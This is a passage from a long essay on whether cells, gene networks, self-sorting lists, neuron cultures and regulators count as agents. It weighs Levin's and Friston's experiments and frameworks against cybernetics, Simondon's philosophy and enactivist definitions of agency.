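That conclusion concerns plasticity, the range of forms that cells can build, and the experiment supports it well. A 2025 follow-up, *The Morphological, Behavioral, and Transcriptomic Life Cycle of Anthrobots*, also presents such bodies as a way to study plasticity that normal development hides. Their movement needs less explanation, because a ball with cilia on its surface will swim, and the position of the cilia affects how it swims. *AggreBots* (2025) applies this to engineering, describing ciliated bodies that researchers assemble from tissue modules on the principle that the choice and arrangement of cells determine movement.

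### Training simulated genes

In Pavlov's experiments, a dog that repeatedly heard a sound before being fed began to salivate at the sound alone. In 2021 Surama Biswas, Levin and others looked for the same effect in computer models of gene regulatory networks, which are sets of genes whose products switch one another on and off. A network came to respond to a previously neutral stimulus after receiving it together with an effective one, and Levin and Resnik cite this result as a case of learning.

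A very small network shows how this can happen without any change in its connections. Suppose a drug switches on a response gene, but a harmless molecule alone does not. A memory gene switches on only if the drug and the molecule are present together, and its product then keeps it on. While the memory gene is on, the molecule also switches on the response gene. After one pairing, the molecule alone therefore produces the response, because the memory gene is still on.

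This network has learned in the behavioural sense, since its response depends on what it has encountered before. Positive feedback again holds the state in place. Researchers who model cell development describe such memories as attractors, states toward which a network moves from any similar starting point. *A neural network-based model framework for cell-fate decisions and development* compares this process to running downhill in energy to a stored pattern of gene activity. Further stimuli should therefore be able to erase a memory, and *AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models* (2025) found stimuli that do so while leaving every connection in place.

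In *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence*, Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin (2025) report that training not only stores a response but also makes the network more of a unified whole, as measured by causal emergence. A system has causal emergence if causes and effects are stronger in a description that groups its detailed states together than in the detailed description. *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems* distinguishes three families of measures, one of which uses effective information, or how much, on average, setting the system's present state reveals about its next state.

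One example is a system with four states. States 1, 2 and 3 each lead at random to 1, 2 or 3, while state 4 always leads to itself. If an experimenter sets each state equally often, setting 4 gives 2 bits of information about the next state, and setting any other state gives 0.415 bits. The average is 0.81 bits. If the experimenter instead treats 1, 2 and 3 as a single state A, and 4 as state B, A always leads to A and B to B. Setting A and B equally often then gives 1 bit. This coarser description is more informative by 0.19 bits, so the system has causal emergence.

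Nobody would call this four-state system an agent, and recent work suggests that causal emergence is common in such simple systems. *Consilience in Causation* (2025) found causal emergence under every measure of causation it tested, and found the most where the detailed level was noisy. *Engineering Emergence* (2025) found that many systems, even simple ones, have several levels that each contribute to their causal workings. An increase after training is still interesting because it is a change within one system, not just the presence of emergence. But the 2025 study of erased memories found that the networks kept their gains in causal emergence after the memories were gone, so the gain does not measure what a network currently remembers.

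### Lists that sort themselves

The simplest system in this research is a list of numbers. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) rewrote three standard computer methods for sorting lists so that each number moves itself. In their version of bubble sort, a number swaps places with a neighbour if the two are in the wrong order. They also "froze" some numbers to imitate damaged cells that cannot move.

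The lists coped with damage better than conventional programs did. 100 self-sorting bubble lists finished with no errors when each had one frozen number that others could still push aside, and averaged 2.64 errors when each had three. Zhang and colleagues also report delayed gratification, the ability to move away from a goal in order to reach it later. Their measure of progress, the share of numbers that are larger than the one before, sometimes fell and then recovered by more than it had lost. In bubble sort, the average recovery exceeded the loss by 24 per cent with no frozen numbers and by 37 per cent with three. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the list backtracks in response to obstacles, although the program contains no instruction to do so.

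A four-number example suggests a simpler explanation. Each row below follows from the one above by a single swap of neighbours.

| List | Numbers larger than the one before | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 4 1 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 1 4 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 2 4 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 3 | 0 |

The list gets worse before it gets better by the measure in the middle column, but it improves at every step by the measure on the right. The steady improvement holds for any list under these rules, because swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order corrects that pair and leaves the order of every other pair unchanged. Frozen numbers can prevent a swap or change which swap comes next, but they cannot make a swap increase the number of wrong pairs.

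The published figures are consistent with this. A random list of 100 numbers has, on average, 2,475 pairs in the wrong order. The self-sorting versions of bubble sort and insertion sort averaged 2,449 and 2,483 swaps respectively, about one for each wrong pair. The apparent backtracking in these two methods therefore comes from the way Zhang and colleagues scored progress. Selection sort, the remaining method, showed no clear increase in backtracking when the researchers froze more numbers.

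Zhang and colleagues' other main finding is that numbers sorted by the same method cluster, although no method has access to information about which method another number uses. In lists that mixed two methods, the proportion of neighbours of the same type rose from 0.5 to a peak of between 0.65 and 0.72. In control lists, where both types used the same method, it peaked at between 0.57 and 0.65. Zhang and colleagues explain that selection sort needs fewer than half as many swaps as bubble or insertion sort, so numbers using it reach their positions early and end up next to one another. The smallest difference from the controls, 0.65 against 0.61, occurred when they mixed bubble and insertion sort, which are about equally fast.

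Zhang and colleagues' algorithms use negative feedback with a fixed target, in the sense of the term that goes back to the 1940s. Each number's algorithm keeps comparing it with its neighbours and moves it when the order is wrong, which removes the detected error. The paper nevertheless describes the algorithms as "purely open-loop with no feedback", since none of them checks whether its last move worked.

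### Neurons that play Pong

In the video game Pong, a player moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022, *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*) connected the game to living neurons grown from mouse embryos or human stem cells on a chip covered with electrodes. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the culture through the location and rate of their pulses. Activity in one part of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in another moved it down.

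Points in a game can't reward neurons in a dish, so the experimenters needed another consequence for hitting or missing. They based it on the free-energy principle: if neurons act to make their inputs less surprising, they should avoid whatever leads to unpredictable input. The experimenters therefore gave the culture four seconds of unpredictable pulses after a miss, and the same brief, regular burst through all its electrodes after a hit.

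Kagan and colleagues compared the first 5 minutes of each 20-minute game with the last 15, across 399 sessions. Their controls were chips without cells, cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball, and a simulated paddle driven by noise. Only the cultures that played with information and feedback improved. The human cells did worse than most of the controls at first and better than all of them later. Greater activity does not explain the improvement, because the simulated paddle moved more than the cultures' paddles and did not improve. However, the 239 sessions with playing neurons came from only 20 cultures, which seemed to relearn the game in every session.

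A second experiment varied what happened after a miss. Some cultures received the unpredictable pulses, some received silence, and for others the ball bounced and play continued. Only the cultures that received the pulses improved over time. Those that received silence still performed better than those whose game continued, so information about the ball was not enough without some consequence for missing it.

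This is good evidence of learning from feedback, but weaker evidence for the free-energy principle, partly because surprise inside the cultures did not match how much they learned. Kagan and colleagues used the unpredictability of the neurons' activity as a stand-in for surprise. It rose after random pulses, as they had predicted, but it rose even more after silence, even though the cultures learned less from silence. They call the results supportive but not conclusive.

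They also give an explanation in terms of known chemistry. Neurons that are active together tend to strengthen their connections, a process called Hebbian plasticity. A regular burst after a hit could strengthen the connections that had just produced the hit, while random pulses after a miss could disrupt the connections that had failed. The patterns of stimulation also differed between conditions, and Kagan and colleagues accept that this makes their conclusions tentative. One control they propose is stimulation unconnected to the game. If a culture received the pulses triggered by another culture's play, it would get the same input but could not influence it. Improvement in that group would be evidence against the explanation that cultures learn from consequences.

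The paper's language drew more criticism than its data. Kagan and colleagues call the cultures sentient, meaning "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. In a 2023 reply in the same journal, other neuroscientists objected to the claims of sentience and intelligence, and *Playing Brains* (2023) examined the ethical questions these claims raise. The objection to "sentience" is sound, because most people use the word for the capacity to feel, which the experiment did not measure. The paper's definition is also broad enough to include a phone that adjusts its brightness to the light in a room and learns its owner's preferences.

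Computer programs can also learn Pong. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025) compares how quickly the cultures learn the game with how quickly programs learn it through deep reinforcement learning, a method that uses rewards. But a system can learn quickly without being able to feel.

### Predicting how a culture will learn

*Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (Isomura, Kotani and colleagues, 2023) reports the most demanding test of the principle in living cells. Cultures of rat neurons received a version of the problem of picking out one voice at a noisy party. Two hidden signals switched on and off independently. Half of the 32 electrodes copied the first signal 75 per cent of the time and the second 25 per cent, and the other half did the reverse. Over 100 sessions, some neurons came to respond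 mainly to the first signal and others to the second. A drug that blocks a receptor involved in learning weakened the effect.

Isomura and colleagues accept that fitting the principle to their data would prove little, so they estimated a model from the first 10 sessions alone and used it to predict the other 90. At the end, the predicted connection strengths differed from those estimated from the full data by less than 4 per cent, and the model predicted more than 80 per cent of the neurons' responses in session 100.

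The model also predicted the effect of drugs that change how excitable neurons are. It treats a neuron's firing threshold as a prior belief about how often a hidden signal is on. In a simulation, setting this belief too high or too low prevented the network from separating the signals. Drugs that made the real neurons more or less excitable had the same effect.

These predictions could have failed, and a 2025 review, *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, calls the work the most direct evidence so far that cultures perform this kind of inference. But the experiment tested a specific model of a single layer of simplified neurons, in which connections change by Hebbian plasticity and a homeostatic process keeps activity in check. Isomura and colleagues had shown earlier that the equations for this network have the same form as variational free energy.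 Someone could therefore have made the same predictions by treating the equations as a theory of neurons, without mentioning beliefs.

Isomura and colleagues answer that the principle contributes something because it determines the balance between the two kinds of plasticity. They point out that a simple Hebbian rule cannot separate the signals. This is a fair defence of free energy as a guide to choosing a model, but it does not show that only this theory could have led to the balance. In an earlier experiment, *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation*, Isomura's group had already explained the same ability by a modified Hebbian rule while calling it consistent with the free-energy principle.

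The 80 per cent figure would also be more informative if compared with a simpler forecast. Every session used the same sequence of pulses, so a model that assumed no change after session 10 might predict many of the later responses. The cultures learned to distinguish two causes, but they could not affect the input they received, so the experiment does not test action.

### What each result requires

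| Result | Simplest explanation that is enough |
|---|---|
| Xenobots and anthrobots move, and xenobots replicate | Contracting cells, beating cilia and cells that stick together, with no set-point |
| Xenobots close their wounds | At most a fixed set-point for shape |
| Lists sort themselves despite damage | A fixed set-point: no neighbours in the wrong order |
| Flatworms keep growing two heads, or go back to one | A set-point that a brief disturbance can reset |
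| Simulated gene networks respond to a neutral stimulus | Learning, through a gene that stays on |
| Cultures improve at Pong | Learning from the consequences of activity |
| Cultures separate two hidden signals | Learning from input, without action |

Whether the experiments show more than regulation therefore depends on the experiment. A thermostat with a fixed setting can't account for the flatworm results, and explaining the results from the cultures and gene networks requires learning. But "learning" covers very different abilities. The gene network needs only one self-sustaining gene to link two stimuli, while a Pong culture has to change the activity of a large network according to what happened after it moved the paddle.

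### Did the vocabulary of agents lead anywhere new?

Levin and Resnik argue that the mental vocabulary is justified because it has led to discoveries. They write that biologists can always explain a surprising result in terms of molecules afterwards, but that knowing the molecules was not enough to find it. This is a better defence than pointing out that a result can be described in mental terms, but its strength varies from case to case.

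The argument is only partly convincing for the flatworms. T. H. Morgan, a pioneer of regeneration research, had already suggested that electrical differences might determine which end of an animal grows a head. In the 1940s and 1950s, Marsh and Beams used electrical signals to control the head-to-tail axis of regenerating flatworms, according to *The Flatworm Macrostomum lignano Is a Powerful Model Organism*. The idea that a body can store a changed target is also old. Levin himself notes that deer farmers have long known that a wound to an antler can lead to an extra branch at the same place on the new antlers that grow the next year.

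The new step was to cut the normal-looking worms again. Thinking of the body plan as a memory made this an obvious experiment, because a memory can be present without any visible sign. But "memory" and "set-point" are engineering terms as much as psychological ones, and the 2017 paper describes circuits and switches. Its explanation does not depend on a worm's tissue wanting two heads.

The conditioning of gene networks is a stronger case, because the idea for the experiment came from describing the networks in the language of behavioural science rather than chemistry. A chemist studying a drug has little reason to give it repeatedly with an inactive substance and then give the inactive substance alone, but someone who thinks of Pavlov's dogs does. In 2022 Levin and Biswas filed a patent application for a practical use of the idea, treating disease by pairing a drug with an inactive substance.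 Whether this works in patients is a separate question.

The Pong experiment is another success of this kind, although the idea came from Friston's theory, not Levin's. By using unpredictability as a penalty, the experimenters could train cells that have no need for food or points. The sorting lists show the risk of this approach. Looking for delayed gratification led Zhang and colleagues to an unusual experiment, but it also led them to interpret as behaviour what was mostly a property of their measure.

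Levin and Resnik accept that judging a vocabulary by the discoveries it leads to may take decades, so they also rely on Levin's test of how much control an experimenter gains for how little effort. Their example is a 24-hour treatment that led a vertebrate's leg to regrow over a year and a half. Such efficiency is valuable in medicine but a poor sign of agency. A single hormone can make a tadpole turn into a frog, and biologists discovered that without treating the tadpole's tissues as minds.

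A prediction made in advance would be more persuasive. *Collective intelligence* describes a suitable experiment, in which researchers cut off the head of a flatworm that has half its stem cells from a species with a different head shape. The new head might match one species, fall between the two, or keep changing from one shape to the other. The paper points out that no existing model predicts which will happen. It calls the outcome a collective decision by the cells, but that description does not predict it either.

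## Do Friston and Levin restate the equivalence that Simondon rejected?

Friston and Levin both draw on cybernetics, and much of this influence is documented in published papers. Neither repeats the cybernetic equivalence between machines and organisms in its original form. Friston's principle covers both because it covers everything that lasts, including stones, and Levin denies that calling something a "machine" describes what it is. But Simondon objected to the method behind the equivalence as well as to its conclusion, and his objection to the method applies more to Friston than to Levin.

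### Must a regulator be a model?

The clearest link between Ashby's homeostat and Friston's generative models is the theorem in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). Engineers at the time often modelled a system, such as the traffic around an airport, before designing a controller for it, but they regarded this step as optional. Conant and Ashby set out to prove that it was necessary.

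They measure a regulator's success by the entropy, or average surprise, of the outcomes. A regulator is optimal if it makes this entropy as small as possible. Suppose cold, mild and hot days are equally common at a greenhouse with a heater that can add 8 degrees and a vent that can remove 8.

| Weather | Temperature if nobody intervenes | Best response | Resulting temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 12 °C | Heater | 20 °C |
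| Mild | 20 °C | Nothing | 20 °C |
| Hot | 28 °C | Vent | 20 °C |

If nobody intervenes, the three temperatures are equally likely and the entropy is ln 3, or 1.10 nats. With the best responses, the greenhouse is always at 20 °C and the entropy is 0.

Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state of the system. Suppose that on cold days the regulator sometimes used the heater, which brought the greenhouse to 20 °C, and sometimes did nothing, which left it at 12 °C. It could lower the entropy of the temperature by always choosing the response that led to the more common of the two, so it was not optimal. An optimal regulator can vary its response to cold only if every response it uses leads to the same temperature, and then it can drop all but one of them and do no worse. Conant and Ashby call a regulator that has one fixed response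 to each state a model of the system.

That is much less than the title suggests. If the greenhouse had two identical heaters and the regulator chose between them at random, it would do its job perfectly without being a model in this sense. Conant and Ashby acknowledge such regulators and call them "unnecessarily complex". The rule may also give several states the same response. If it did so for mild and hot days, nobody could tell from the regulator's behaviour which kind of day it was. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls Conant and Ashby's title and summary perhaps the most misleading in mathematics, because people who make a model usually want to reconstruct the system's variables. Low entropy does not guarantee a good outcome either, since a stronger heater that held the greenhouse at a constant 60 °C would also score 0 but kill the plants.

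Conant and Ashby nevertheless concluded that the brain, so far as it succeeds as an efficient regulator for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment. The systems Friston's principle describes also keep their average surprise low and count as modelling what lies outside them.

The 1970 paper had already moved beyond simple feedback. Conant and Ashby call regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because it cannot begin until something has gone wrong. When a blast of icy air hits a cow, for example, nerves in its skin respond before its blood has cooled, and its brain temperature rises without falling first. The emphasis on anticipation in active inference is therefore a continuation of cybernetics.

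In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a version that applies to every successful regulator, but it relies on an observer to interpret the regulator's states as beliefs. Suppose a thermostat's heating is on only while the room is between 18 and 20 °C, and off only while it is between 20 and 22. An observer can read "on" as the belief that the room is between 18 and 20, and "off" as the belief that it is between 20 and 22. Virgo and colleagues show that an observer can assign beliefs in this way to the states of any system that can keep things within acceptable limits, and that the beliefs will change as a reasoner's would when new readings arrive.

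The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state. Its model therefore consists of one belief, that the situation is acceptable, and never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and contrast it with a detective's, which changes with every clue. On their account, the observer also chooses what to treat as the agent, what goal to give it and how to interpret its success. They began their work partly to understand Friston's 2019 monograph, and they leave open whether their result has a precise connection to the free-energy principle. If it does, regulating something guarantees having a model only in the sense that a doorstop has one, and the interesting differences are in how much the model changes with experience.

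In *The Cybernetic Bayesian Brain*, Anil Seth (2015) explicitly traces predictive processing to cybernetics and Ashby. Predictive processing is the theory that the brain infers the causes of its sensory signals by reducing the difference between the signals it expects and those it receives. Historians usually trace it to Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physicist who described perception as unconscious inference. On Seth's version, the brain's first task is to keep the body's essential variables within limits, and it predicts heartbeat and blood chemistry as well as sights and sounds. In *Requisite Complexity*, Crutchfield similarly describes the whole field of complex-systems research as a "revival and extension of Norbert Wiener's cybernetics".

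Friston's version of the likeness between organisms and machines is broader than Wiener's but weaker. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* presents active inference as an account of the form that adaptive behaviour must take "irrespective of the substrate", which recalls McCulloch's remark that energy was immaterial to the problem of signals in closed paths. But the cyberneticists claimed a likeness only among self-regulating things, whereas Friston and colleagues describe a principle so simple that it is "(almost) tautological", and it also applies to things that regulate nothing. Learning that a torpedo and a cat both satisfy it is a little like learning that both have mass. Simondon had no reason to deny such a likeness, and his objection applies only when someone treats it as an account of what a living thing is.

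### "Machine" as a way of dealing with something

*Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)* (Levin, 2025) includes a diagram adapted from the 1943 classification of behaviour by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow. Levin replaces its either-or divisions with a spectrum from passive matter to human self-reflection, and compares the spectrum to the periodic table.

The direction of the comparison has also changed. Wiener and his colleagues used engineering concepts to explain purpose in animals, whereas Levin tests cells, chemical networks and computer programs with methods that psychologists developed for animals. Levin and Watson (2025), in *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down*, start from an apparent mismatch. Groups of cells solve problems in ways that look unlike the behaviour of machines, yet biologists usually interpret the chemical and electrical events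 that make this possible by comparing them to machinery.

Levin's solution in the essay is to treat calling something a machine or a mind as a proposal for how to deal with it, rather than asking which description is true. An orthopaedic surgeon should treat a patient's body as a mechanical device and a psychotherapist should not, and both can be right about the same patient. Researchers then have to find out by experiment how a specialist in regenerative medicine should view the patient's cells. Levin rejects the claim that "living things are machines" as firmly as its opposite. He adds that even simple machines are not machines in the usual sense, because every formal model leaves out some of what a thing can do.

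He also complains that people who contrast life with machines seldom specify whether they mean the predictable devices of the twentieth century, today's rather different ones, or anything that engineers could ever build. Levin largely agrees that the machines people have made so far are nothing like life, but expects such statements to have "a very short shelf-life". He does not want to replace the old boundary with a new one either, and told Thought Economics that he was "not especially excited about drawing a category of living versus non-living".

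Taken literally, this position neither asserts nor denies the cybernetic equivalence, because the equivalence is a claim about what things are. But Levin does not keep to this position. The same essay allows that a synthetic system "may or may not have a degree of true mind", and nobody can settle that question by choosing a toolkit. He also writes that he has staked his laboratory career on the existence of goals and preferences in cells, which is a stronger claim than that it is useful to treat cells as if they had them.

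Levin's main argument against a divide between life and machines also does not apply to Simondon. Levin attacks people who think that only wet chemistry can support a mind, or that only evolution can make one. He imagines an eloquent visitor from space who is shiny and metallic and may have come into being with other minds' help, and asks whether its composition or origin should count against it. Simondon could answer that they should not. He classed a living greenhouse flower as artificial and allowed that a machine could come to resemble a natural object. He required a living being to go on forming itself, a view that Barthélémy, in *Life and Technology*, sums up as "continual genesis". The visitor might meet that requirement. Their remaining disagreement is about method, because Levin judges a system by how it responds to an experimenter, and Simondon refused to base any comparison of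 animals with machines on outward behaviour.

### An indirect literature

Scholars have connected Simondon with fields close to Friston's and Levin's work more often than with either man. Di Paolo (2016), in *Gilbert Simondon and the enactive conception of life and mind*, relates him to enactivism, which explains the mind through the activity by which an organism maintains itself. Rijssenbeek and Blok (2025), in *New Encounters Between Life and Technology*, apply his theory of individuation to synthetic biology. They credit it with showing what living things and technology share "without reducing life forms to machines", and use it to examine creations on the border between the two, of the kind that Levin's laboratory makes.

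The media philosopher Erkan wrote the closest of these works to Friston, *A Promethean Philosophy of External Technologies, Empiricism, & the Concept*. It argues that Simondon's criticism of Wiener anticipated second-order cybernetics, the later school of Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, and applies this history to deep learning and predictive processing. None of these works sets out to judge both Friston's and Levin's frameworks by Simondon's criteria. The four questions drawn from Simondon's work therefore have no settled answers in print, and the answers below are inferences from the writings of Simondon, Friston and Levin.

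### Starting from a finished individual

Friston asks what things must do if they exist, and his derivation begins with a system that already has a boundary and typical states. Simondon objected that negative feedback presupposes a finished individual, and his objection also applies to Friston's derivation.

Friston has a partial reply. In a 2013 simulation, he let the particles of a "primordial soup" move and influence one another until they settled into a cluster, then worked out the cluster's Markov blanket from the connections between particles. A boundary can therefore arise in a model without anyone drawing it beforehand. But the cluster formed through the rules of attraction, repulsion and chemistry, and Friston described it in terms of free energy afterwards.

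Levin does better here, because the formation of individuals is his subject. In his 2019 paper, he asks how coherent individuals result from the activity of smaller agents. He answers that the self develops over time, its boundary expanding as cells connect through gap junctions and contracting when a tumour breaks away. But the smaller agents are already individuals, each with its own set-points. *Synthetic Cognitive Development* (2014), which applies Simondon's ideas to machine intelligence, credits Simondon with the first thorough criticism of treating individuals as basic and their formation as secondary. Levin does the same at a lower level when he builds large selves out of small ones.

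In a 2015 paper cited in *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, Friston, Levin and two colleagues also modelled growth, by simulating cells that all carry the same model of the finished body. Each cell uses the signals around it to infer its place in the body, and moves and specialises accordingly. The simulation explains how cells could coordinate without a supervisor, but not where the body plan comes from, since every cell has the plan before there is a body.

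### New ends, or old ones in disguise?

Simondon held that a slave who revolts adopts a new end, which no calculating machine can do. An analyst using active inference would describe the revolt through the slave's generative model. The analyst could say that the slave always assigned a high probability to being free, and that new evidence showed rebellion had become the best way to get there. Or the analyst could say that the preference itself changed, and add to the model a higher level that governs when preferences change.

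Either model can fit the behaviour, because the analyst can always add a level and redescribe any change of ends as the pursuit of a more general end that was there from the start. The formalism allows for new norms but provides no way to distinguish a new norm from an old one discovered late. Simondon's contrast between a living being and a machine depends on that distinction.

Levin's flatworms meet part of Simondon's demand, so they seem to offer what the formalism lacks. After exposure to octanol, they can go on growing two heads indefinitely. A thermostat returns to the setting its owner chose, whereas these worms restore a form that neither their genes nor an engineer had fixed as the only one. But Simondon's conversion is a change that a being makes in itself to absorb something it could not otherwise cope with. The drug reset the worms' target, and the second head did not solve any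 difficulty they were in.

The flatworms that grow barium-resistant heads are a better candidate. A disturbance leads them to form a new structure that deals with it. Simondon might still object that the end is unchanged, since the worm had a working head before and has one after. By that standard the worm resembles Ashby's homeostat, which also searched for new means to a fixed end. But the homeostat's possible combinations were all built in, and nobody has shown whether the worm selects an inherited response or constructs a new one.

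### Can typical states describe growth?

Simondon thought earlier philosophers had failed to understand individuation because "only one form of equilibrium was known—stable equilibrium" (quoted in *Synthetic Cognitive Development*). The standard derivation of the free-energy principle assumes a steady state, which looks like this stable equilibrium, although a system in a steady state may keep moving.

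Very pure water can stay liquid at −5 °C for hours before it freezes. Over the long run it is nearly always ice, so the long-run probabilities make the liquid a very surprising state for as long as it lasts, and they don't explain why it lasts. If an observer uses only the hours before freezing, liquid is typical, but the distribution leaves out the change to ice. An organism presents the same problem, since its long-run state is death.

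The principle works well for a milder kind of metastability, in which a system jumps back and forth between two conditions and its steady distribution has two peaks. A flatworm that can regenerate with either one head or two might be an example. Embryos are harder to describe because growth changes which variables exist. A fertilised egg has no elbow, so there is no probability distribution over its elbow angle. A physicist could avoid this problem by tracking every molecule from the start, but most of the molecules in the adult's arm were outside the egg then and entered the body later as food. The sorting of variables into internal, external and blanket states would therefore have to change as the embryo took in food.

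Chollat-Namya and Montévil, in *What Drives the Brain?*, ask whether minimizing entropy can account for open-ended changes in how a living thing is organised. They use a brain under psychedelic drugs as a test, and call it a paradoxical case for the free-energy principle.

Friston's defenders can reply that the objection is out of date. The version of the principle that Friston and colleagues published in 2022 assigns probabilities to whole paths through time, and a path need not return to where it began. Frogs' eggs nearly always become tadpoles and then frogs, so that sequence is a typical path. An embryo that recovers from an injury returns to this path, not to an earlier state. The biologist C. H. Waddington called this kind of stability homeorhesis, to distinguish it from homeostasis.

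The path version removes the objection for development that follows the usual course of a species. It helps less with the growth that interested Simondon most, in which the outcome is new. To give a path a probability, someone has to write down the variables and the law by which they change, and these must already allow for the new structure. The path version can then describe water freezing, as physicists could before, but it can equally describe water cooling or a thermostat warming a room. Like the principle of least action, it fits every path, so it is compatible with metastable growth but does not distinguish it from a return to the set-point.

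Levin's experiments fit Simondon's picture more easily. When frog skin cells form a xenobot instead of covering a tadpole, a change of circumstances brings out a possibility that ordinary development never uses. Levin's recent theory of a Platonic space fits less well. In that theory, the forms of bodies and minds exist before anything embodies them, so only the embodiment of the xenobot's form is new. Simondon's whole theory of individuation opposes the idea that a form exists complete before matter receives it.

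### Information for whom?

A room at 17 °C is too cold for the person who lives in it, not for the thermostat. Virgo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion mathematically. The beliefs and norms they attribute to a regulator belong "to the observer as much as to the agent itself", and another observer might attribute different ones. Their theorem does not distinguish between a thermostat, which regulates a room, and an organism, which regulates its own temperature. Simondon would want to know why the organism differs. Virgo and colleagues suggest that an answer might come from a theory that counts as good exactly those states in which the system still exists, instead of letting the observer choose which states are good.

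Seth's version of predictive processing already leans that way, since a brain that predicts the body's chemistry is predicting quantities its own survival depends on. So does Levin's account of cells, in which a stressed cell gives off signals because its own condition has departed from a set-point. But Levin also holds that any description of a system reflects the observer's aims as well as the system. If so, whether a voltage means anything to a flatworm depends partly on the experimenter. The two-headed worm does not support this, because its voltage pattern affects where the next head grows whether or not anyone has measured it.

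## What do critics say living things have that machines lack?

Many critics of the free-energy principle think a living thing can have goals of its own because failure can kill it, as when a bacterium finds no food. A thermostat comes to no harm if it fails to warm a room, and in their view it has only the goal its owner sets. Most of these critics are enactivists, who trace the mind to self-maintenance and build on the work of Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, two biologists who in the 1970s described the living cell as a system that produces itself.

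### A cell that keeps itself going

Van Es and Kirchhoff (2021), in *Between pebbles and organisms*, explain the idea with three processes in a cell. Metabolism, the network of chemical reactions inside the cell, makes the membrane. The membrane separates these reactions from the surroundings and controls what passes in and out. The cell takes in nutrients and expels waste through the membrane, and so gets the matter and energy that metabolism needs to continue.

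Organizational closure (enactivists often write "operational closure") means that the processes in a system depend on one another in a way that maintains the system. Such a system can still depend on its surroundings. A cell needs sugar from outside but doesn't make it, so the sugar supply is not part of the cell's network of mutually dependent processes. A biologist can therefore work out what belongs to the cell by tracing which processes enable which, without first deciding what the cell is for.

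The cell is also precarious, meaning that it soon falls apart if its metabolism stops, whereas a parked car is still a car. The cell's enzymes, the molecules that speed up its reactions, break down, and it needs other enzymes to make new ones.

Enactivists derive norms from this combination. Because the cell lasts only as long as it keeps working, some events help it last and others threaten it. Sugar is good for the cell and poison is bad for it, regardless of any observer. This is their answer to Simondon, who asked for whom information has meaning.

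### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, turn this account of the cell into a definition of an agent. They start from an ordinary description of an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in an environment. They draw three conditions from this description: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

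Individuality means that a system separates itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to separate it from its surroundings, the observer, who is also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that an agent must define its own boundary, as a cell does by making its membrane.

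Interactional asymmetry means that the system is an active source of what happens between it and its environment. This is surprisingly hard to define. An agent need not supply the energy, since a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with small movements. Statistics about which side influences the other don't settle the matter either. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in nearly the same way, with gravity in control of both. Barandiaran and colleagues propose instead that an agent changes the conditions under which it interacts with the world:

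rate of change of S = F(S, E)

rate of change of E = G(S, E)

change in p = H(S).

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and p stands for some of the conditions that govern how they affect each other. The first two equations treat agent and environment alike. The last equation applies only for a limited time and gives the agent a special role. For example, the diver uses muscles to go from standing on rock to falling through air, and the rock does nothing comparable. Barandiaran and colleagues call this account of asymmetry incomplete.

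Normativity means that the system regulates its interactions according to a norm it can fail to meet. A planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity, so it has no norms. The norm must also come from the system, not from an observer who judges its performance. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the three conditions to five cases.

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
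| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell that water enters by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother keeps warm | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium that swims toward food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Watt governor arguably meets the asymmetry condition, because its arms adjust the steam valve and so change the conditions under which steam drives the engine. But it doesn't make or maintain its own parts, and the mill owner decides what speed is right. It therefore fails on individuality and normativity, the two conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues base on closure.

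They write that life is sufficient for agency, but that other self-sustaining networks, such as patterns of brain activity or social habits, might also qualify. In *I Act Therefore I Live?* (2025), Tomczyk uses this openness to ask whether groups of people, or people combined with machines, can be autonomous agents. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces agency from the first self-maintaining cells to human autonomy.

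### Processes that rebuild their own structure

Nave thinks a loop of processes is too easy to find in machines to set living things apart. One of her examples is the control centre of Britain's electricity grid, which keeps the power lines at 400 kilovolts. The centre itself runs on electricity, so it depends on its own success. If it fails and the country has a blackout, backup generators can run it for only a limited time. But its copper wires and silicon chips will still be there when the power returns, so it can carry on as before. In a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 242 Kathryn Nave* (2026), she makes the same point about a robot that seeks sunlight to charge the solar panels that power its search.

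Her alternative is constraint closure, which she takes from the biologists and philosophers Maël Montévil, Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio. A constraint is a structure that makes something new possible by restricting a process. For example, hot gas expands in every direction, but a cylinder makes it push a piston one way. A factory made the cylinder, and the engine does nothing to replace it. A cell's enzymes and membrane are also constraints, but the reactions they make possible rebuild the enzymes and the membrane. In a system with constraint closure, the structure and the activity therefore depend on each other.

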